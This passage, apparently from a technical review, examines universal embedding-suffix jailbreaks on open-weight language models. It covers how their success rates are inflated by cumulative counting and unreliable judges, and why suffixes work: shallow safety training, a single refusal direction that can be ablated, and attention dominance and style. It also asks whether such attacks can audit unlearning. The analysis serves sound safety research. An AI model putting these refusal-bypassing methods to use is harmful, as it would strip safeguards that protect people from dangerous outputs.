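The cumulative rate is 100%, although no version works on more than three of the five requests. The inflation can be larger with 20 versions. If each independently had a 20% chance of working on any given request, the cumulative rate would be 98.8%. Successive versions of a real suffix resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller than in this example.

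In the 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues say they report the cumulative rate unless otherwise noted, and they note no exception for the three HarmBench figures. The 97.5% and 96.25% are therefore probably the combined success rates of 20 suffixes. It is less clear how many suffixes the Llama 2 figure combines. In the comparison with fine-tuning, the attack reached 91.6% after 20 iterations, and the normal schedule of one check every ten iterations would have produced only two or three versions by then.

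Reporting the 60% from step 100 would also be wrong, because the person choosing that version had already seen the test results. If 20 suffixes each have a true success rate of 80% and their results are independent, the best of them will score about 88% on 80 test requests by luck. *LARGO* (2025), which optimises a universal suffix in embedding space and then turns it into readable text, has a version of this problem. Its test requests are separate from its training requests, but it measures success on the test requests after every round and stops once the rate passes a threshold.

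A developer who wants to know whether a model can be made to answer at all should use the cumulative rate, which counts any success, because someone who holds the weights can keep all 20 suffixes and try them in turn. But that rate should be compared with the rate for a model that gets the same number of tries without an attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 for each of 160 unmodified requests, with the randomness of its output set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, with one answer per request, the figure was 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, which raises both figures. The HarmBench experiment has no such baseline for its held-out requests.

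### Who decides that an answer is a success

The preprint looked for refusal phrases, and the published paper used HarmBench's trained classifier. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared a list of refusal phrases with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They ran eight text attacks on three models, with 50 requests from AdvBench. GCG's average success rate was 66% by the phrase list and 27% by the language model. For an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu, the figures were 96.0% and 2.7%. When they read 50 of the answers to translated requests, they found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

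Phrase lists can also undercount successful attacks, because they count a compliant answer as a refusal if it includes a word of apology. An attack based on persuasion scored 92% on Vicuna by the phrase list and 100% when a language model judged the answers. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so their study shows that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

HarmBench's classifier should be better than a phrase list, but it flags too many answers as harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked it against human votes on 596 answers. It caught 97.4% of the answers that people considered harmful, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. If the second figure held for Llama 3-CB, about 64 of the 77 successes would be real, which is 80% of the 80 requests. This estimate is rough because the share of correct flags depends on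 how common harmful answers are.

Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate under an imperfect judge as

reported rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models.

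Such errors become more likely with repeated checks. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed answers as successes and its errors are independent, a request on which all 20 suffixes fail still has a 64% chance of counting as a cumulative success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study with Schwinn as its corresponding author, compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found this problem in real attacks. On one model, an attack that draws a very large number of answers looked like the strongest, but it became the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

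In the same study, the judges often did little better than guessing on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. HarmBench's classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1's answers to unmodified requests. This sample was unusually difficult because another automated judge had already labelled every answer in it harmful, rightly or wrongly. Accuracy over all answers would be higher. The study didn't include embedding attacks. According to the study, circuit breaking may lead to more judging errors because it trains a model to produce incoherent text in response to unsafe requests. Two of the three held-out results come from models with that defence.

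Some evidence suggests that the classifier does not flag everything these models write. In the 2024 paper, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all had a success rate of 0% on Llama 3-CB under this classifier. The embedding attack had more chances per request, but the gap between 0% and 96.25% is hard to attribute to false alarms alone.

### Fluent, toxic and possibly wrong

Schwinn and colleagues also measured the quality of the text using perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text and high for gibberish. They expected that unnatural vectors might spoil the model's writing, but answers under attack had lower perplexity than normal answers on every model they tested, with the largest difference on Mistral. This rules out widespread gibberish but not repetition, which is also easy to predict.

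The preprint measured toxicity with toxic-bert, a classifier that scores offensive language from 0 to 1. Scores rose significantly under attack for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for Vicuna. The preprint acknowledges that the classifier reacts to explicit content and often misses subtler harm. Dangerous instructions in neutral language could score close to zero.

The paper also reports that a lower attack loss goes with more toxic answers, which would support using the loss as a guide. However, its chart shows the number of toxic answers in each range of loss, not the percentage of answers in that range that were toxic. If most answers had a low loss, most toxic answers would too, even if loss and toxicity were unrelated.

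None of these measures checks whether an answer is correct, or even whether it addresses the request. One of the three sample answers in the paper responds to a question about getting away with murder by explaining how to commit fraud. It would probably count as a success because it is fluent and contains no refusal. Schwinn and colleagues list the lack of a correctness check as a limitation, and say they don't know whether aiming for an agreeable opening leads a model to make things up more often. They did check for correct answers in their tests on unlearned knowledge, where the held-out success rates were much lower, partly because the model had known few of the answers to begin with.

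### What a sound test needs

A better experiment on the maths tutor might train suffixes on 100 cookery requests and use 50 travel requests to choose the suffix's length and when to stop training. The researchers would then choose one suffix and run it once on several hundred requests about poems, letters and films. *HarmBench* (2024) supports part of this design by providing separate validation and test requests, with a separate classifier for each. Its validation set includes 40 standard requests, which would be enough for a rough choice between checkpoints.

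The change of topic matters because a random split can put near-copies of the same request in both the training and test sets, and success on a reworded training request is weak evidence of success on a new subject. AdvBench contains many near-copies. Three of the twelve requests that failed on Mistral ask, in almost the same words, for a text promoting illegal drugs. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 of AdvBench's 520 requests, a subset that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid duplicates.

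*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) shows how to test whether a suffix works on new examples, although it uses a text suffix and a different attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing. The researchers optimised a suffix on 10 examples, then tested it on 198 others from the same dataset and 500 from another.

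At a success rate of about 96%, a test on 80 requests gives a confidence interval nine percentage points wide, and a test on 800 would narrow it to less than three. Training several suffixes from different starting points would also show how much the result depends on the search.

Two control runs would also help. One would test the held-out requests with the unoptimised starting text of the suffix, since the English sentences used for the circuit-breaking models might have some effect by themselves. The other would prefill the opening words of the target response without a suffix, to show how much of the success prefilling could explain.

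Finally, someone has to check whether the answers are correct. A cook can easily check the tutor's pancake recipe, but checking answers to dangerous requests takes an expert, or substitute questions with known answers.

### Newer models

Literature searches in December 2026 found no held-out test of a universal embedding suffix on any reasoning model, or on any model released in 2025 or 2026.

The closest test is in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which ran the embedding attack on 21 open-weight models, including several from the 2025 Qwen3 family. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack increased harmful answers only mildly compared with attacks that retrain the weights. The 2024 paper reported success rates of nearly 100%, but it used a different measure. Hossain and colleagues averaged a score for how specific and convincing the answers were, and they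 excluded settings that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. They also tried 40 settings per model and reported the most harmful result, which tends to overstate an attack's success. They don't specify in the main text whether the attack used one suffix for all requests or whether it was tested on requests it was not trained on.

Other recent work tunes vectors for each request separately. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) adjusts the embeddings of the request itself and adds no suffix. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) does the same to test a defence, and reports that such attacks almost always succeed unless the attacker faces tight restrictions. Its test requests come from a "held-out validation set", but the attack optimises on those same requests, so the results don't show whether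 the tuned vectors work on other requests.

Reasoning models could behave differently because they write out their reasoning before they answer. A suffix tuned to produce "Sure" might change only the start of that reasoning, and the model could still end up refusing. Alternatively, the agreeable start might carry through to the answer, as it does in older models.

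## Why can one suffix change the answer to many different requests?

Safety-trained models refuse very different requests in much the same way, so a suffix that interferes with refusal need not be tailored to each request. The toy example of the universal attack made a similar assumption, that the suffix affected every request through the same vector. Researchers have offered four explanations for why real models might behave like this: safety training mostly affects the first words of an answer, refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's internal values, suffixes greatly reduce the request's influence, and suffixes impose a strong style. All four could be true. Most of the evidence comes from text suffixes.

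### Safety training that affects only the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have no safety training. On harmful answers, their predictions differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Llama 2's chat version began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests.

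The first few words of a response strongly affect whether the model complies. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Base models have already learned that compliance rarely follows such an apology in ordinary text, so safety training can succeed by making the apology likely and changing little else.

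Suppose the maths tutor starts with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and, after that, gives the soup recipe with probability 0.95. The recipe appears about once in a thousand attempts, so the tutor looks safe. If a suffix raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.9, the probability of a recipe rises to about 0.86, and the same would be true of requests for bread or pancake recipes.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun to comply with a harmful request. People who write example answers don't begin by complying and then refuse. A model that trains on its own answers seldom produces a harmful opening, so training seldom penalizes what follows one.

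Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by training Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. After this training, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer produced harmful output in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%, and the success rate of GCG on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Shallow training therefore seems to explain much of the success of text suffixes, though they still worked on about one request in five. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also links depth to resistance against prefilling. Its training method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100 of the answer.

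A model can continue a harmful answer even when its internal values mark the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) prefilled the answers of four small models with "Sure, here is". For the requests the models complied with, a simple classifier reading their internal values at the end of the request gave average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1. The prefilled words come after the request, so they could not have changed these values. Kwon also blocked the early answer's attention to the prefilled words in a base model, which cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The base model had no safety training to overcome, so an agreeable opening probably works mostly through ordinary text continuation.

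The signal also remains available later in the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the tokens that start the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer makes the signal easy to read, and easier as the answer gets longer.

At least some text suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that prefilling such an opening worked better with GCG suffixes than with a meaningless suffix such as a row of exclamation marks. If the GCG suffixes only produced the opening, they would not have helped once it was prefilled.

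### One direction for refusal

Each layer of a language model updates a vector at every position in the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over harmful requests, averaged them over harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They then removed this direction from the model's internal values as it ran:

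x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here x is an internal vector and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 5), then x · r̂ is 7 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component left along r̂.

Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. If refusals on all subjects depend on the same direction, a suffix that suppresses it after a request about cooking will probably also suppress it after one about travel.

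"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B, with 128 harmful requests. The model's activations along the refusal direction stayed high when random tokens were added to the requests, but the adversarial suffix lowered them to about the level of harmless requests. The paper acknowledges that one suffix on one model is limited evidence, and that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

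They also note that a different 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions separate in certain layers, and hypothesises that some attacks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, examined more attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a set of human-written templates. On three models, all four shifted the internal values roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests but left the attack text in place, the success rates fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed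 only the suspected cause.

The largest study of which suffixes carry over to new requests is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025). They made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, on each of four models, and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for. This gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination, they measured

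- how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without a suffix,
- how far the suffix pushed the internal values back along that direction, and
- how far it moved them sideways, at right angles to it.

A stronger push was associated with more success on all four models. It was the most important of the three measures on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction mattered more. More sideways movement was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two. Together, the three measures and their interactions explained about 69% of the variation in success on Qwen 2.5, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

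Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on any model. For the maths tutor, a suffix tuned on a request about soup might therefore work about as well on a request about camping as on one about bread.

Ball and colleagues also changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a stronger push. The average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.4% when they gave the push the most weight. A stronger push therefore seems to help, but is not enough by itself.

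The refusal direction may itself be a product of repetitive openings. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that training on a refusal pushes the model's final internal values towards the vector for its first word. If every training refusal begins with "Sorry", these pushes nearly coincide. Labunets measures the variety of first words with a quantity called stable rank, which in this case is

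1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word)

The effective number of first words is 1 if all refusals start with the same word and 4 if four words are equally common. In experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, refusals with more varied openings were harder to disable by removing one direction. Other researchers have found several independent refusal directions, so describing refusal as one direction is a simplification even where removing that direction works well.

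### Crowding out the request

A suffix sits just before the template tokens, the markers between the user's message and the reply. These tokens receive information through attention, the step in which each position adds up weighted contributions from earlier positions. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how much of this information comes from the suffix.

One study generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each tuned on a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. A suffix's universality score is the share of these instructions on which it works. Most suffixes scored above 2%, and the strongest scored between 20% and 60%.

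When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, nearly all of the successful attacks they sampled failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to later positions only occasionally made them fail. They also paired successful attacks with failed ones on the same instruction, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

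To measure how much the suffix contributes, they used a dominance score:

D = (c · v) / (v · v)

Here v is the sum of everything attention adds to the last template token in a given layer, and c is the suffix's part of that sum. Suppose the request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), so v is (4, 1). The suffix's score is then 13/17, or 0.76, and the request's is 4/17, or 0.24. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including hand-written ones that pressed the model to comply.

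Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The correlation also held among attempts the model refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of success. Still, dominance leaves most of the differences in universality unexplained.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried strengthening and weakening the mechanism. To strengthen it, they changed the search to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix. To weaken it, they ranked the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention score and shrank the top 1% to a tenth of their size. They tested the weakened models on 1,500 attack prompts that normally succeeded about 60% of the time.

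| Model | Average universality, % (normal → strengthened) | Attack success, % (normal → weakened) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2 → 20.9 | 60.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1 → 38.6 | 60.0 → 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 → 9.5 | 60.0 → 23.7 |

Weakening the mechanism lowered the models' scores on two general tests by at most 2.2 percentage points, so this change didn't simply break the models. The strengthened search had a large effect on Llama 3.1 and a small one on Qwen 2.5, whose suffixes were already fairly universal.

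These results fit well with the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention components that contribute most to that direction. When the adversarial suffix was added, these components attended less to the request and more to the suffix. If less of the request reaches the last positions before the answer, it is less likely to trigger a refusal. The model can still answer the request because the positions in the reply can attend to it directly.

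### Suffixes that impose a style

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) made adversarial suffixes without using any harmful requests. They took 1,000 harmless requests and had Llama 2 answer them in one of two styles, poems or structured points. After filtering out anything harmful or of low quality, they tuned one suffix per style, both as free vectors and as real tokens, to produce answers in that style. They then appended the suffixes to the AdvBench requests and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

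| Model | Points, embedding | Points, text | Poem, embedding | Poem, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.4 | 67.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.1 | 88.3 | 89.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.6 | – | 5.4 | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 98.4 | – | 91.8 | – |

The poem suffix is a useful control because it changed the style of Llama 2's answers but hardly affected its refusals. It turned 94.2% of answers to harmless requests into poems, close to the 98.4% success rate of the point-by-point suffix. Tuning a suffix on a thousand compliant answers is therefore not enough to get past Llama 2's training, and the style of those answers also matters. Mistral refuses less reliably, which may be why even the poem suffix got past its refusals.

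Zhao and colleagues think that some styles are features strong enough to override the request. They compared the model's final internal values for the request alone, the suffix alone and the two together. With the poem suffix on Llama 2, the values for the two together had a correlation of 0.95 with those for the request alone. With the point-by-point suffix, they were closer to those for the suffix alone, with a correlation of 0.78.

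The same pattern appeared when they retrained Llama 2's weights on the harmless answers without using a suffix. The model then complied with 80.4% of harmful requests after training on answers written as points, 14.2% after poems and 20.2% after ordinary answers. This suggests that the effect comes from the style and doesn't depend on unusual vectors.

Zhao and colleagues also tuned suffixes on harmful requests and then appended them to harmless ones. Some of these suffixes gave the answers a recognisable style, such as computer code or constant repetition, but others did not. One text suffix produced bullet points. The researchers suspect this is because harmful answers often consist of step-by-step instructions.

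The experiment can't fully separate the effect of style from the effect of the opening words. An answer that starts with a numbered list can't open with an apology, so the point-by-point suffix might work partly by changing how the answer begins.

### Do the findings on text apply to embedding suffixes?

Of these studies, only Zhao and colleagues' tuned embedding suffixes. The work on shallow training used prefilling and text suffixes, and the evidence on the refusal direction and attention dominance came from text attacks.

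Shallow training is the easiest of these explanations to extend to embedding attacks. It requires only that the model continues from an agreeable opening, however that opening was produced, and embedding attacks usually optimise for such an opening. The other two would carry over only if embedding suffixes suppressed the refusal direction or dominated the template tokens, as text suffixes do. This is plausible because both kinds of suffix pass through the same layers. Yu and colleagues also report that removing the refusal direction approximates the most damaging change an attacker could make directly to the model's internal values, but an embedding suffix controls only the input and may not be able to produce that change.

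Free vectors might also work in ways that text cannot. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that tuned vectors placed before an input can make a model do some things that real tokens cannot, although some theoretical limits still prevent them from reprogramming the model at will.

Researchers could test this directly by repeating the text experiments with embedding suffixes. They could restore the refusal direction while the suffix is present, or block attention from the suffix to the template tokens, and see whether the refusals return. If they did not, the embedding suffixes would have to work through a different mechanism.

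Unlike some text suffixes, vectors tuned for one model can't simply be reused on another. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tuned universal prompts of 80 free vectors, placed them before the request, and tested them on held-out AdvBench requests. The prompts could make the model they were tuned on more harmful, though the results varied considerably between runs. They mostly had no such effect on other models, even ones with embeddings of the same length.

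Gupta and colleagues explain the failure of embedding suffixes to transfer between models with two networks that compute the same function using different internal coordinates. Suppose the first network's output depends only on the first coordinate and the second network's only on the second. Adding the vector (2, 0) changes the first network's output by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. A change to the text would affect both outputs equally, because each network converts the text into its own coordinates. Two chat models could therefore both have a refusal direction but need different vectors to suppress it, so the failure to transfer doesn't show that embedding suffixes work by a different mechanism than text suffixes.

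## Does the attack reveal what a model knows, or put the answer in?

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget information such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous instructions. This training, called unlearning, may remove the knowledge or only stop the model from expressing it. Schwinn and colleagues used embedding suffixes to find out which had happened. If an unlearned model answers correctly under attack, the suffix may have brought out knowledge that survived in the weights, which is called elicitation. But a suffix consists of thousands of freely chosen numbers, which could themselves encode the answer. In that case, called answer-forcing, the model would produce an answer that isn't stored in its weights.

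If the attacker tunes the suffix to produce the full answer, a successful attack is almost no evidence of what the model knows. But when the target is only "Sure, the answer is", and the suffix works on held-out questions, the answers must come from somewhere other than the target, most likely the model. The experiments that meet both conditions are small and lack some important controls.

### Questions about Harry Potter

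The main test used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 simple questions about the books, along with agreeable openings for the replies that did not give the answers away, and the researchers checked them by hand. They tuned suffixes towards these openings and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right keyword. When asked to name Hagrid's giant spider, the model wrote "Sprinkles" without the attack, but under attack it gave the correct name, Aragog, after some rambling text.

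| Model and method | Correct answers, % | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 34.5 | 1 |
| Unlearned model | 3.6 | 1 |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling without an attack | 27.8 | 100 |
| Unlearned model, individual suffixes | 25.5 | many |
| Unlearned model, universal suffix, same questions | 30.9 | many |
| Unlearned model, universal suffix, held-out questions | 28.6 | many |
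| Unlearned model, suffix and repeated sampling combined | 38.2 | many |

Schwinn and colleagues point out that the universal suffix brought the unlearned model's score to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. However, the original model had one attempt at each question, while the attack counted as successful if the keyword appeared at any check during the run. The main text says there were 20 checks, but the appendix says 100 for the unlearning experiments. The highest held-out score also comes from a variant that reads text from all 32 layers of the model as well as the usual output. With 100 checks and 32 layers, each question could have 3,200 chances to produce the keyword.

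Repeated sampling is a fairer comparison. Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 random answers to each question from the unlearned model, without a suffix, and found the keyword for 27.8% of the questions, only about three percentage points below the result with the universal suffix. When they used only its normal output, the model answered 23.8% of the held-out questions with the best suffix, slightly less than with sampling on the full set.

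The attack therefore adds little to what sampling can do, but the sampling result is evidence that the knowledge survived. Sampling can't have put the answers in, because it involves no tuning towards them. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, because a hundred attempts at naming Harry's best friend could produce "Ron" by chance. Sampling from a model that was not trained on the books would show how often this happens, but such a model would be hard to find.

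The held-out figures also rest on few questions. The percentages imply that Schwinn and colleagues tested on 42 questions when they trained on a quarter of the data, and on 28 when they trained on half. The best of the twelve held-out results, 28.6%, is therefore 12 correct answers out of 42, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 44%. The other results were as low as 7.1%, depending on the split, the number of vectors and the layers. With half the questions used for training, the best result was 17.9%, or 5 out of 28. Schwinn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that less training data helps, but the gap could easily be chance.

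Some of the success may also come from prefilling, as in the tests on harmful requests. Several sample answers start twice. One repeats the words "Harry's two best friends are" before naming Ron and Hermione, as would happen if the software had inserted the opening and the model had then begun its own answer. Such an opening might bring out the answer without any suffix, but the paper reports no test of the opening alone.

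### Invented authors and a real book

TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious content, has an advantage over Harry Potter because a model that predates it can't know the answers. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on this content, then made it unlearn 1% of the data with two methods. The first, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. The second, gradient difference, also continues training it on the data it should keep.

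They scored answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words an answer shares with a reference answer. Without an attack, the two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26. Universal suffixes tuned towards "Sure, the answer is" raised the scores to between 0.50 and 0.54 on the training questions, and to between 0.46 and 0.52 on held-out questions. (The appendix's text gives a held-out score of "up to 0.41", which doesn't match its table.)

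A higher ROUGE score doesn't always mean a more accurate answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "The recipe needs red lentils and cumin" and the model writes "The recipe needs green peas and mint". The two sentences share four of their seven words, so the score is 0.57, even though every ingredient is wrong. A suffix that only made the model write complete sentences in the style of the reference answers could raise the score considerably.

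*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tests whether models can recover unlearned knowledge from five examples about the forgotten concept. It counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which rewards shared words in the same order, is at least 0.30, so the answer about green peas would pass. But ROUGE can track correctness well. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which attacked models with text prompts on TOFU, ROUGE-L scores correlated at 0.924 with a judge's scores across 1,280 answers.

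The missing control is a copy of Llama 2 that was never trained on TOFU. If the same suffix procedure raised its score from 0.28 to 0.50, the improvement would not come from surviving knowledge. If the score barely changed, elicitation would be a much better explanation.

Schwinn and colleagues also tried to extract training data from Llama 3 8B. They used 527 pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book for training and another 100 for testing. Each input contained an instruction to continue a paragraph from the book and the first sentence of a pair. The universal suffix made the second sentence more likely. On the test pairs, it raised the ROUGE-1 score from 0.11 to 0.22.

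They present this as evidence that embedding attacks can extract training data, but this is weaker evidence than the question-and-answer tests because the targets were real sentences from the book. The suffix could have picked up the main characters' names, the typical sentence length or the habit of writing dialogue, any of which would help with unseen sentences from the same book. The score of 0.22 is also far from the 1 that verbatim recall would score.

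A better test would repeat the procedure on a novel published after the model was trained. If a suffix tuned on 527 pairs from that novel also doubled the score on the other 100, the improvement with Harry Potter wouldn't require the model to remember the book. The experiment doesn't include this comparison.

### A suffix can force any text

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest criticism of these audits in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They measured how many vectors it took to make a model produce a given answer. They reasoned that if unlearning works, an unlearned model should need more vectors than a model that still has the knowledge. For each question, they tuned a separate suffix towards the complete correct answer for up to 3,000 steps. When the search failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16.

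The table shows the average number of vectors needed on TOFU.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

It took about as many vectors to extract the answers from a model that had never seen the invented authors as from a model trained on them. None of the differences was close to statistical significance, but the number of vectors needed varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of three to four, so the experiment can't rule out small differences. When Chen and colleagues let the search run for 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

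They then replaced the answers with random strings of letters, digits and symbols, which no model could have memorised. A single vector could make the model produce 150 random characters, and ten vectors could make it produce more than 400. Some searches failed and had to be restarted, but no string needed more than ten restarts. The available computing time set the limit of 400, so longer strings may be possible.

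They conclude that embedding attacks are too powerful for auditing unlearning, because the attacks "can elicit any information from the LLM", whether or not it was in the training data. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, accepts the argument and warns that such attacks can produce false positives.

Chen and colleagues argue that an attack which succeeds on every model can't show that a particular model has kept its knowledge. They do not claim that the unlearning methods work. They mention that the Harry Potter model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when they put it in a chat format and reworded the prompts by hand. They used no optimisation, so this result supports the view that the model had kept its knowledge.

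### How much text fits in one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* shows that a vector can easily hold an answer. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a model and tuned one vector until the model could reproduce a whole passage from it. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The limit was 792 tokens for sequences of random words, which the model can't predict from context.

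Kuratov and colleagues separate what the vector contributes from what the model can predict by itself:

information gain = H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector)

H is the model's total uncertainty about the text, measured in bits. Suppose H is 50 bits for a sentence in a recipe, and falls to 5 bits when the vector is added. The vector has supplied the other 45 bits. If the model had already memorised most of the recipe, so that H was only 10 bits without the vector, the vector would need to supply at most 10.

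For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was about 4,900 bits on old books, 4,800 on fan fiction published after October 2024 and 4,500 on random words. The old books were probably in the model's training data and the fan fiction was not, but the longest passage that fitted into one vector was 1,568 tokens for both. The researchers conclude that the vector stores the text itself and that the model's familiarity with a text helps little.

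These figures suggest why the number of vectors is a poor measure of what a model knows. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary, a 40-token answer contains at most about 680 bits, and a single vector can supply several thousand. If the search runs for long enough, one vector is enough whether the model knows most of the answer or none of it. Measuring the information gain for each answer might reveal differences that are too small to change the number of vectors.

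A universal suffix has to share its capacity between requests. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tuned changes to the embeddings at the start of a random text so that the model would continue with a chosen sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that worked half the time followed a simple rule:

t = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of embeddings the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each embedding's numbers that the attacker may change, and n is the number of texts, each with its own target, that the same change must handle. The constant κ depends on the model. It was 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and about 128 for one with 1.4 billion.

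With κ = 128, one fully controlled vector can fix 128 tokens for one request, 16 tokens for each of 8 requests, or about 1 token for each of 100 requests. Fort tested at most 8 texts at once, so the last figure is an extrapolation. Larger models may also have a higher κ. A universal suffix tuned on full answers could therefore still store short answers to a few dozen training questions. Sharing the capacity across requests makes answer-forcing harder, but testing on questions outside the training set does much more to rule it out.

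Text suffixes can also carry answers, but less efficiently than embeddings. In Fort's model with 70 million parameters, controlling one output token took about eight attack tokens, while one attacked embedding controlled about 24 output tokens. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) calculates that a text prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. It also shows that optimised text prompts can raise a model's score on material it is supposed to have forgotten, which suggests that they can add knowledge to the input. Restricting an audit to real tokens therefore does not rule out answer-forcing.

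### What a vector cannot teach

Storing a text is different from teaching a model a new skill. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove that a specially built model could use a single vector as a lookup table, with an entry for every possible one-token input. They argue that real models don't work this way, because models trained on ordinary tokens have no mechanism for reading such a table.

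Their main result concerns vectors placed before the request. In a single attention layer, such a vector changes the output at each position from t to

t′ = (1 − w) · t + w · v

where w is the share of attention that goes to the added vector and v is the vector's own contribution. Suppose v is (0, 2) and w is 0.25. A request with output (2, 0) then gives (1.5, 0.5), and one with output (0, 4) gives (0, 3.5). The added part is (0, 0.5) both times. Attention to the parts of the request shrinks by the same proportion everywhere, so the vector can't make the layer focus on a different word.

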